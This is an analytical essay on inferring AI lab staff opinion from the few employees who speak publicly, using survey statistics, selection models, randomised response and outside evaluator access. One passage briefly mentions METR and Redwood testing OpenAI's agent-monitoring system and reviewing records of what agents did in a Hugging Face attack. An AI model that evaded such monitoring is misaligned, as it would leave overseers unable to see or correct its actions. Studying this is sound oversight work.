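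error = correlation between speaking and opinion × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of opinion

Here f is the fraction of employees who spoke. The correlation is between whether an employee spoke and whether they are a critic, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The standard deviation measures how divided the staff are. It is zero if everyone agrees, in which case one person's opinion is enough to know everyone's, and it peaks at 0.5 if they split evenly. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds regardless of how the speakers came to speak.

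In the example, 83% of the speakers and 20% of the staff are critics, so the error is 63 percentage points. With 12 speakers out of 1,000, f is 0.012 and the middle term is 9.07. The standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. The correlation is therefore 0.633 ÷ (9.07 × 0.4), or about 0.17.

The correlation of 0.17 is close to the maximum of 0.22, which would have required all 12 speakers to be critics. The maximum is low because only 12 people spoke, so most critics were silent, as were most other employees.

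Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate answer on average. For the 12 volunteers it is 0.4, so their estimate is less accurate than one based on a single random employee. One employee's answer can only produce an estimate of 0% or 100% critics. If the true share is 20%, the typical error of that estimate (the square root of the average squared error) is 40 points, while the volunteers' estimate is off by 63.

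#### Why more volunteers help so little

If both groups spoke ten times as often, the lab would have 120 speakers, 100 of them critics. The error would still be 63 points and the effective sample size would still be 0.4. A researcher who treated the speakers as a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 95% from the original 12 speakers and about 76% to 89% from the 120. Neither interval contains the true 20%, but the larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

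Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey. Even a correlation that small would make the answers of 2.3 million voters, 1% of those eligible, only about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400. He compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

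More volunteers reduce the error if the correlation stays the same. If half the lab's staff spoke and the correlation were still 0.17, the error would fall to 7 points. Even then, the 500 speakers would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 32 randomly chosen employees.

#### What the identity cannot do

Nobody can calculate the correlation from the speakers alone, as both Meng and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) stress. The figure of 0.17 came from assuming that 20% of the staff are critics. If 80% were critics, the same 12 speakers would be off by only 3 points, and their estimate would be more accurate than one from a random sample of a hundred employees. Meng could work out the correlation for Trump's supporters because the election revealed the result, and he suggests using such figures as a starting point for the next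 election. AI labs have no equivalent vote that reveals what the whole staff thinks.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to researchers who had used the identity to criticise two very large surveys on Covid-19 vaccination. It argues that the correlation can rise without any increase in sampling bias. In the lab example, when the number of speakers grows from 12 to 120, the correlation rises from 0.17 to 0.58, although critics are still 20 times as likely to speak as others. The reply also objects that the identity leaves out other errors, such as wrong answers. For example, an employee who praises her lab to please her manager would count as contented.

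### Weighting by team, seniority and tenure

Pollsters routinely correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. Suppose 200 of the lab's staff work in research and 800 do other jobs, and nine of the 12 people who spoke publicly are researchers.

| Group | Staff | Speakers | Critics among the speakers | Staff each speaker represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
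| Research | 200 | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 3 | 2 | 267 |

Weighting each speaker by the number of colleagues they represent gives 711 critics, or 71% of the staff. This improves on 83% but is still far from 20%. The weighting corrects for researchers speaking more than accountants, but not for critical accountants speaking more than satisfied ones.

The method works only if critics in each group are as likely to speak publicly as their colleagues. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and it may not hold.

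The small number of speakers also makes the estimate unstable. Three people now represent 800, and if one of the two critics among them had been content, the estimate would have been 44% instead of 71%. Meng shows that unequal weights always add some error, so they help only if they reduce the correlation enough to compensate. A researcher who also adjusted for seniority and tenure might divide the staff by five teams, three ranks and three lengths of service, which makes 45 groups. At least 33 of them would contain no speaker.

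Outsiders also lack much of the information they would need. Labs don't publish how many people work in each department or how long they have been there, though LinkedIn profiles give a rough idea. Reporters often leave out an anonymous source's team and rank to protect the source's identity.

Health surveys show how little weighting can accomplish even with good data. Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, studied household surveys in seven African countries in which 84% of the 142,706 eligible people gave a blood sample. Some people who suspect they have HIV refuse to be tested, much as employees with something to lose may refuse to talk. The researchers compared four estimates of the percentage of people infected. These are some of their results for men.

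| Method | Tanzania | Malawi | Lesotho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who took the test | 3.3% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Weighted for who took part | 3.8% | 8.9% | 19.3% |
| Missing results filled in from similar people | 5.4% | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| Selection model | 7.9% | 9.2% | 24.3% |

Weighting changed the raw figure by at most 1.3 percentage points in each of the seven countries. The other methods sometimes changed it a great deal, but their estimates differed. In Malawi, filling in the missing results nearly doubled the estimate for men, while the selection model barely changed it.

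### Heckman's selection model

A selection model tries to correct for the differences that weighting misses. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, developed the original version and applied it to women's employment, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. The researcher estimates two equations together, one predicting who enters the sample and the other predicting the outcome, and allows their unexplained parts to be related.

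In practice, the estimate needs something that affects whether people speak but not their opinion. Suppose the lab chooses 500 of its 1,000 staff at random and guarantees that they won't lose their jobs or shares over anything they say publicly.

| Half of the staff | Speakers | Critics among them | Critics' share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Guarantee | 200 | 60 | 30% |

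The two halves were alike to begin with, so the guarantee persuaded about 150 more people to speak, 30 of them critics. Critics were 20% of this group, compared with 60% of those who would have spoken anyway. The remaining 300 people in the protected half stayed silent. If they resemble the 150 whom the guarantee persuaded, 60 of them are critics, and critics make up 24% of that half. A selection model is a more elaborate version of this projection that assumes a shape for the relationship between speaking and opinion. Heckman's simple version assumed a bell curve.

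McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, used something close to such an experiment. In a rural area of South Africa, 45% of the women whom surveyors contacted in 2010 agreed to an HIV test, and 27% of those tested positive. The true rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 68%, depending on how many of the untested women were infected. Late in the year, interviewers began offering households a food voucher, which raised participation by 25 percentage points. Among people who took the test, the infection rate was higher for those who had received a voucher. Since a voucher doesn't affect whether someone has HIV, the people who usually refused were probably more likely to be infected. When the researchers used the voucher and the interviewer's identity to correct for refusals, they estimated the rate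 for women at 37%, compared with 28% when they filled in the missing results from women with similar characteristics.

The results for men were less reassuring. The model estimated a rate of 33% using only the voucher and 21% using only the interviewers, with wide margins of error around both. It can give quite different answers depending on which variable the researcher uses.

Lab data contain few variables like the voucher. Vested shares make it safer to speak, but they may also make an employee fonder of the company. Long service brings savings, which also make it safer to speak, but it brings disillusionment too. A visa that depends on the job discourages speaking and may have little direct effect on opinion. But employees with such visas differ from their colleagues in other ways, and outsiders rarely know who has one. Journalists, like interviewers, vary in how well they persuade people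 to talk, but journalists choose whom to call, whereas managers assigned the South African interviewers to districts. Twelve speakers are also far too few; McGovern and colleagues had more than 11,000 test results.

### Changes in the law and releases from contracts

A new law can change who is free to speak without changing how a company treats its staff. The state laws that narrowed nondisclosure agreements come closest to this. Sockin and colleagues attributed the harsher reviews that followed to people reporting more, not to workplaces getting worse, because companies that can no longer hide misconduct have, if anything, a reason to commit less of it. Complaints to the federal agencies for job discrimination and workplace safety also rose. California's law was especially useful because it applied to agreements that employees had already signed, while the laws in Illinois and New Jersey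 did not.

But the laws arrived amid heavy news coverage of nondisclosure agreements, and that coverage explained part of the effect. News stories can change what people think of their employer as well as their willingness to say it. Publishers' interests may change too. Holstead and colleagues found that most of the extra press coverage after such laws concerned legal issues and corporate responsibility, so a count of published accounts partly measures what editors wanted at the time.

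OpenAI's release of its former staff in May 2024 is a worse candidate. In the same two weeks, those people learned that the company had threatened its employees' equity, and they read Jan Leike's attack on its priorities. Some will have thought less of OpenAI as a result. The release also covered most of them at once, so few comparable people remained under the old terms. The exception for mutual agreements left some people bound, but if those were mainly Anthropic's founders, they are a poor comparison group.

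Google's contract change in autumn 2026 might eventually provide a fairer test. People who joined DeepMind just before and just after it removed the post-employment clause should hold similar opinions but have different contracts. But Google has said it will not enforce the clause against anyone who leaves, so the two groups may feel equally free to speak. It will also take years for enough of them to leave.

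Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only one filter. Suppose a release from the contracts raises the number of critics who speak from 10 to 15. The contracts had then been silencing a third of the critics who would otherwise have spoken, but the test doesn't show whether those 15 come from a group of 100 or 500.

### A procedure for readers

A reader with only public information can make a careful estimate. The steps below use the example lab and invented figures for the filters.

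1. **Define the population and the opinion.** Here the population is everyone who worked at the lab during the year, including people who left, and the opinion is a serious objection to the lab's conduct. A worry about AI in general does not count.
2. **Count who was eligible to speak.** Use a company filing or the best available headcount, add the leavers, and note the date. In the example the total is 1,000.
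3. **Count the speakers by one rule.** Search for praise as hard as for criticism, and count each person once. This gives 10 critics and 2 others.
4. **List the filters and their directions.** For each one, decide whether it makes critics more or less likely than others to appear in the count, and by roughly how much. Do this before calculating any result.
5. **Multiply the filters and convert the product into a range.** Use the formula from the section on speaking rates.
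6. **Check how much one person matters.** Reclassify one speaker in each direction and see how far the range moves.

| Filter | Effect on critics relative to others | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics have more reason to speak | Raises their rate | × 20 | × 40 |
| Critics leave more often, and leavers speak more freely | Raises their rate | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| Press coverage makes criticism easier to find | Raises their rate | × 1 | × 2 |
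| Contracts, equity and fear | Lower their rate | × 0.25 | × 0.75 |
| Combined ratio | | 5 | 90 |

A ratio between 5 and 90 means that between 5% and 50% of the staff are critics. Reclassifying one speaker widens the range to between 3% and 69%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject claims that 90% or only 1% of the staff are critics.

The combined ratio applies only to the kind of statement that the reader counted. Suppose another 40 contented employees post about a product launch. A reader who includes them counts 10 critics and 42 others. Dividing odds of 10 to 42 by the old ratio of 20 would suggest that only about 1% of the staff are critics. The true share is still 20%, and the estimate is too low because contented staff are now about as likely to speak as critics, so the ratio has fallen to about 1.

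Employees who speak favourably should be treated the same way as critics. If 12 of another lab's 1,000 employees gave interviews and ten of them praised its leaders, worst-case bounds would put the share of staff who admire the leaders at between 1% and 99.8%. Here selection favours admirers over critics, because admirers risk little by speaking, may get help from the press office, and can please a manager with their praise.

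### Whether such corrections can justify any conclusion

A sceptic could object that anyone can get the answer they want by choosing a suitable ratio. A loyal manager can assume a ratio of 245 and conclude that only 2% of the example lab's staff are critics, while an opponent of the lab can assume 0.56 and conclude that 90% are.

The objection is right about single estimates based on a freely chosen ratio. But leaving the figures uncorrected doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who treats the speakers as representative has assumed a ratio of 1 without saying so. Both sides have to defend their ratios once they write them down. The manager has to explain why critics would be 245 times as likely to speak when contracts and unvested shares discourage them. Contented employees have little reason to talk to a reporter, so the opponent has to explain why they would do so almost twice as often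 as critics.

A researcher can make her estimate harder to manipulate by publishing her filters before she counts the speakers and using the same ones for every lab, unless she can point to a difference, such as a harsher exit contract. She can also report the whole range instead of its most convenient point. A later survey could prove that range wrong. If she said 5% to 50% and a well-run secret ballot found 70%, she would have to revise her filters for the next lab.

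## Getting answers from employees who did not volunteer

A survey of randomly chosen staff would make most of these corrections unnecessary, because the researcher would decide whom to ask. Some of those chosen would still refuse to answer, and others might answer untruthfully. Researchers can measure or reduce both problems, but usually only with the lab's cooperation.

### Surveying a random sample

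An outside body such as a university needs a complete staff list to draw the sample, and only the lab has one. LinkedIn is a poor substitute, since it showed more than twice as many OpenAI employees as Palazzolo's organisation chart. The lab should hand over the whole list and let the university choose the names, because a lab that chose them could leave out known critics. The university can check the length of the list against an official headcount, such as the one in Anthropic's stock-market filing.

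Suppose the university picks 300 of the 1,000 staff at random at the example lab, where 20% are critics. After three attempts to reach everyone, 210 people (70%) have replied, and 30 of them are critics. If all 90 who didn't reply are content, critics make up 10% of the sample. If all 90 are critics, the figure is 40%. Sampling error widens this range by up to about five points at each end. The range based on the twelve volunteers at the same lab was 1% to 99.8%.

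The response rate a survey needs depends on the claim it tests. Here, 14% of those who replied are critics. Ignoring sampling error, a response rate of about 58% would be enough to reject the claim that most of the staff are critics, even if everyone who did not reply is one. Under the same assumption, showing that critics are less than a quarter of the staff would take a response rate of about 88%.

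The university can contact employees repeatedly and compare those who answered at once with those who answered only after reminders. Differences between the two groups give a clue about the people who never reply.

| Contact | Replies | Critics | Critics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First email | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Reminder | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Phone call | 30 | 9 | 30% |

The rising share of critics suggests that critics are more reluctant to answer, so the 90 people who did not answer probably include many of them. If those 90 resemble the people who answered only after a phone call, 27 are critics, and the estimated share of critics in the whole sample rises from 14% to 19%.

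But fear may keep some people from ever answering, while those who answer late may just have been busy. A better check is to pick 30 of the 90 at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by offering to meet away from the office. If nearly all of the 30 agree, their answers can represent the other 60.

The university has to know who has replied in order to send reminders, and that may frighten critics. It can ask people to fill in an anonymous form and then confirm separately that they have done so.

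### Paying people to review their employers

Incentives can bring in people who would not otherwise bother to answer. In a draft of *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews* (2021), Marinescu, Klein and colleagues first studied this on Glassdoor, the site that Sockin and colleagues used. Glassdoor lets new visitors see three items, such as salaries or reviews, and then requires them to contribute a review to see more.

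The researchers took 188,623 reviews that Americans wrote of their current employers between 2013 and 2016, and compared those written immediately after that demand with the rest. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, they found that unprompted reviews were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 points more likely to give one star. The demand had therefore drawn in a larger share of moderate opinions.

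Unprompted reviews averaged only 0.035 stars higher than prompted ones, but the ranking of some industries differed. Advertising and marketing ranked above consulting in the unprompted reviews but below it in the prompted ones.

Visitors could still leave Glassdoor without writing anything, so the prompted reviews were not a random sample either. The researchers therefore recruited 639 employed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for an experiment that paid 20 cents each. Some had to rate their main employer to get paid, and all of them did. Others could decline and still get the 20 cents.

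With no incentive, 67% of those who had a choice agreed to write a review. An extra 15 cents raised that to 84%, while an extra five cents made no difference. The rate was 82% among people told that a review would help others make good career decisions, although chance could explain that increase.

People who could decline gave their employers an average of 2.30 stars, compared with 4.02 among those who had to answer. That gap is probably overstated, because the statistical test covers 108 people, about the size of the two complete groups, and so seems to include the third of the first group who declined to rate their employer. If they were counted as giving zero stars, those who did answer averaged about 3.45, and the gap was 0.6 stars instead of 1.7. The difference between the two groups' distributions of star ratings was also only weakly significant (p = 0.074).

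Marinescu and colleagues could no longer detect a bias among people who received the 15-cent offer or the appeal to help others, but with only about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate one. The appeal also made people who had no choice about responding rate their employers more harshly, so the wording of an invitation can change people's answers as well as who responds.

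Volunteers' reviews were too extreme in both directions on Glassdoor, but in the Mechanical Turk experiment they erred only toward the negative. The researchers suggest that some employers encourage staff to post praise on Glassdoor, which employers could not do in the experiment. A lab could also encourage praise, so volunteered reviews of it might lean either way.

A small payment is unlikely to persuade someone with millions of dollars in shares to answer a survey. Glassdoor's method might work better. For example, a university could survey employees at several labs and show the detailed results only to those who took part.

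### Randomised response

Employees who agree to answer may still hide their opinions. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, which keeps each person's opinion private even from the researcher. Each employee privately draws one of ten cards. Seven carry the statement "I have serious objections to this lab's conduct" and three carry the opposite, "I have no serious objections to this lab's conduct". She truthfully answers yes or no to the statement without showing anyone the card. Her answer doesn't reveal her opinion, because the researcher doesn't know which statement she drew.

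The researcher can still work out the total. At the example lab, 70% of the 200 critics draw the first statement and say yes, which makes 140 people. Of the 800 others, 30% draw the opposite statement and say yes, which makes 240. The total is 380, or 38% of the staff. If q is the probability of drawing the first statement, then:

yes share = q × critics' share + (1 − q) × (1 − critics' share)

Rearranging this gives the critics' share:

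critics' share = (yes share − (1 − q)) ÷ (2q − 1)

With q = 0.7 and a yes share of 38%, that is (0.38 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 20%.

The cards add random noise, so the survey needs many more people. The table shows how many replies would give a margin of error of five percentage points in a very large workforce where 20% are critics.

| Probability of drawing the first statement | Chance that someone who says yes is a critic | Replies needed |
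|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37% | about 2,260 |
| 0.8 | 50% | about 930 |
| 0.9 | 69% | about 460 |
| 1 (a direct question) | 100% | about 250 |

Better protection therefore requires more replies. With q = 0.7, the randomness of the cards alone would leave a margin of error of about seven points, even if all 1,000 people at the example lab answered. OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to use the method, but a safety team of 30 is too small.

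The method also fails if people don't follow the instructions. A contented employee who draws the second statement has to say yes, which may feel like admitting to an objection. If one in ten people said no regardless of which card they drew, the share answering yes would fall from 38% to 34%, and the estimate would fall from 20% to about 11%.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

METR has access to lab employees that a university would struggle to get, but it has mostly used that access to study models and safety procedures. It did its earliest work with the labs under confidentiality agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned readers not to consider that work an audit of GPT-4 or Claude. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR interviewed "key employees" and received written answers to its questions. Interviewing key employees makes sense for learning how a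 system works, but they are a poor sample for finding out what the staff think.

The terms have varied a great deal since then.

| Work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence but could not edit the report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, October 2026 | Three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's agents | OpenAI redacted some findings |
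| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR team embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Anthropic has no veto but can make narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, 2026 | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |

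The terms of the first project come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Updates* describes the October work at OpenAI.

Before that, in August, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack. According to Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to stop outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed, argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. METR and Redwood could learn from the records what the agents had done without needing employees to volunteer, but not how many employees thought the company had been careless.

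#### Interviews and polls at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees, or 0.3% of the workforce. The interviews were about research speed, not staff opinion of the company. Even if METR had picked fifteen people at random and three had objected to Anthropic's conduct, the true share of critics could have been between about 4% and 48%.

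METR also used informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. But employees choose whether to answer a Slack poll, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer, so a poll inside a lab can have the same selection problem as public statements.

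METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He also conceded, "We redacted a lot," and that this made the work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He explained that the details could help other developers go faster. That reason would hardly apply to a staff survey, since a rival learns nothing about training models from the percentage of employees who distrust their managers.

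#### The embedded METR team

The employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October was a separate, more open arrangement. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. They can publicly object to redactions they think go too far, without revealing the redacted material.

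METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That separation may reassure an employee who worries about who will find out what she said.

The evaluators are only partly independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess, and METR accepts no payment for this work, although labs give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and might not invite back one that embarrassed them. NDTV, relaying Reuters, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

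Under the policy in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR's staff may comment on labs only from public information and should avoid sweeping statements. For example, an evaluator who heard thirty Anthropic engineers complain over lunch could not post that the company's staff were unhappy. The public would learn of the complaints only if METR included them in an official report.

The embedded team could still run the survey described above. METR had proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, and it could choose the interviewees at random from a full staff list. Anthropic has promised not to veto findings about its practices, and that promise should cover a question such as whether employees have seen colleagues skip a required safety test.

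### Compliance reviews with confidential interviews

In a compliance review, an outside organisation checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework, which sets out how the lab will manage severe risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, report that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had committed to commissioning such reviews. They also cite evidence that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

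Employees may censor themselves with a reviewer for much the same reasons that keep them quiet in public. Homewood and colleagues mention a study in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's market value could have the same effect. Nearly everyone at a lab that pays in shares would benefit from either. The paper's proposed remedies include private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what staff may tell the reviewer.

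The lab chooses and usually pays the reviewer, who therefore has a reason to please it. The lab can also decide how much of the review to make public. Homewood and colleagues outline three levels of ambition.

| Level | Main sources | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Organisation charts and public documents | That a review took place |
| More ambitious | Internal procedures and staff interviews | The overall result |
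| Comprehensive | All of these, plus operational and technical records | A summary report |

A lab could commission a review in which nobody interviews its staff. Law firms are particularly skilled at interviewing, but legal privilege may let the lab keep the answers secret. A reader should ask who picked the interviewees, whether a manager or company lawyer sat in, and whether the reviewer could publish an unfavourable result.

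### Companies' own surveys and exit interviews

A lab that surveys its own staff controls what is asked, who is asked and what is published. In 2025 Anthropic published a survey of how 132 of its engineers and researchers used AI at work. METR's survey of 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers in early 2026 also concerned AI tools. People have little to fear from saying which tools they use, so a good response to such a survey doesn't show that they would answer honestly about their managers.

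A lab that wanted outsiders to trust its employee survey could promise in advance to publish every question, the response rate and all the results. Without that promise, it could ask twenty questions and publish only the five with the most flattering results.

Exit interviews reach people whom a staff survey misses. If the company's human resources department conducts them, a leaver who needs a reference or still owns shares has a reason to withhold criticism. An outside interviewer could instead call everyone who left during the year, six months after their last day, and ask the same questions as the staff survey. Calling everyone avoids having to choose whom to interview, although some leavers will refuse.

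Exit interviews need to be paired with a staff survey, because people who leave differ from those who stay. In the earlier example of differential exit, critics made up 43% of those who left and 16% of those who stayed. Combining the two groups gives the correct overall figure of 20%.

The lab would also have to release leavers from their confidentiality agreements for the interview. The interviewer should then publish only totals and combine the results from small teams, because a manager who learned that one of a team's three leavers was critical of the lab could probably guess which one.
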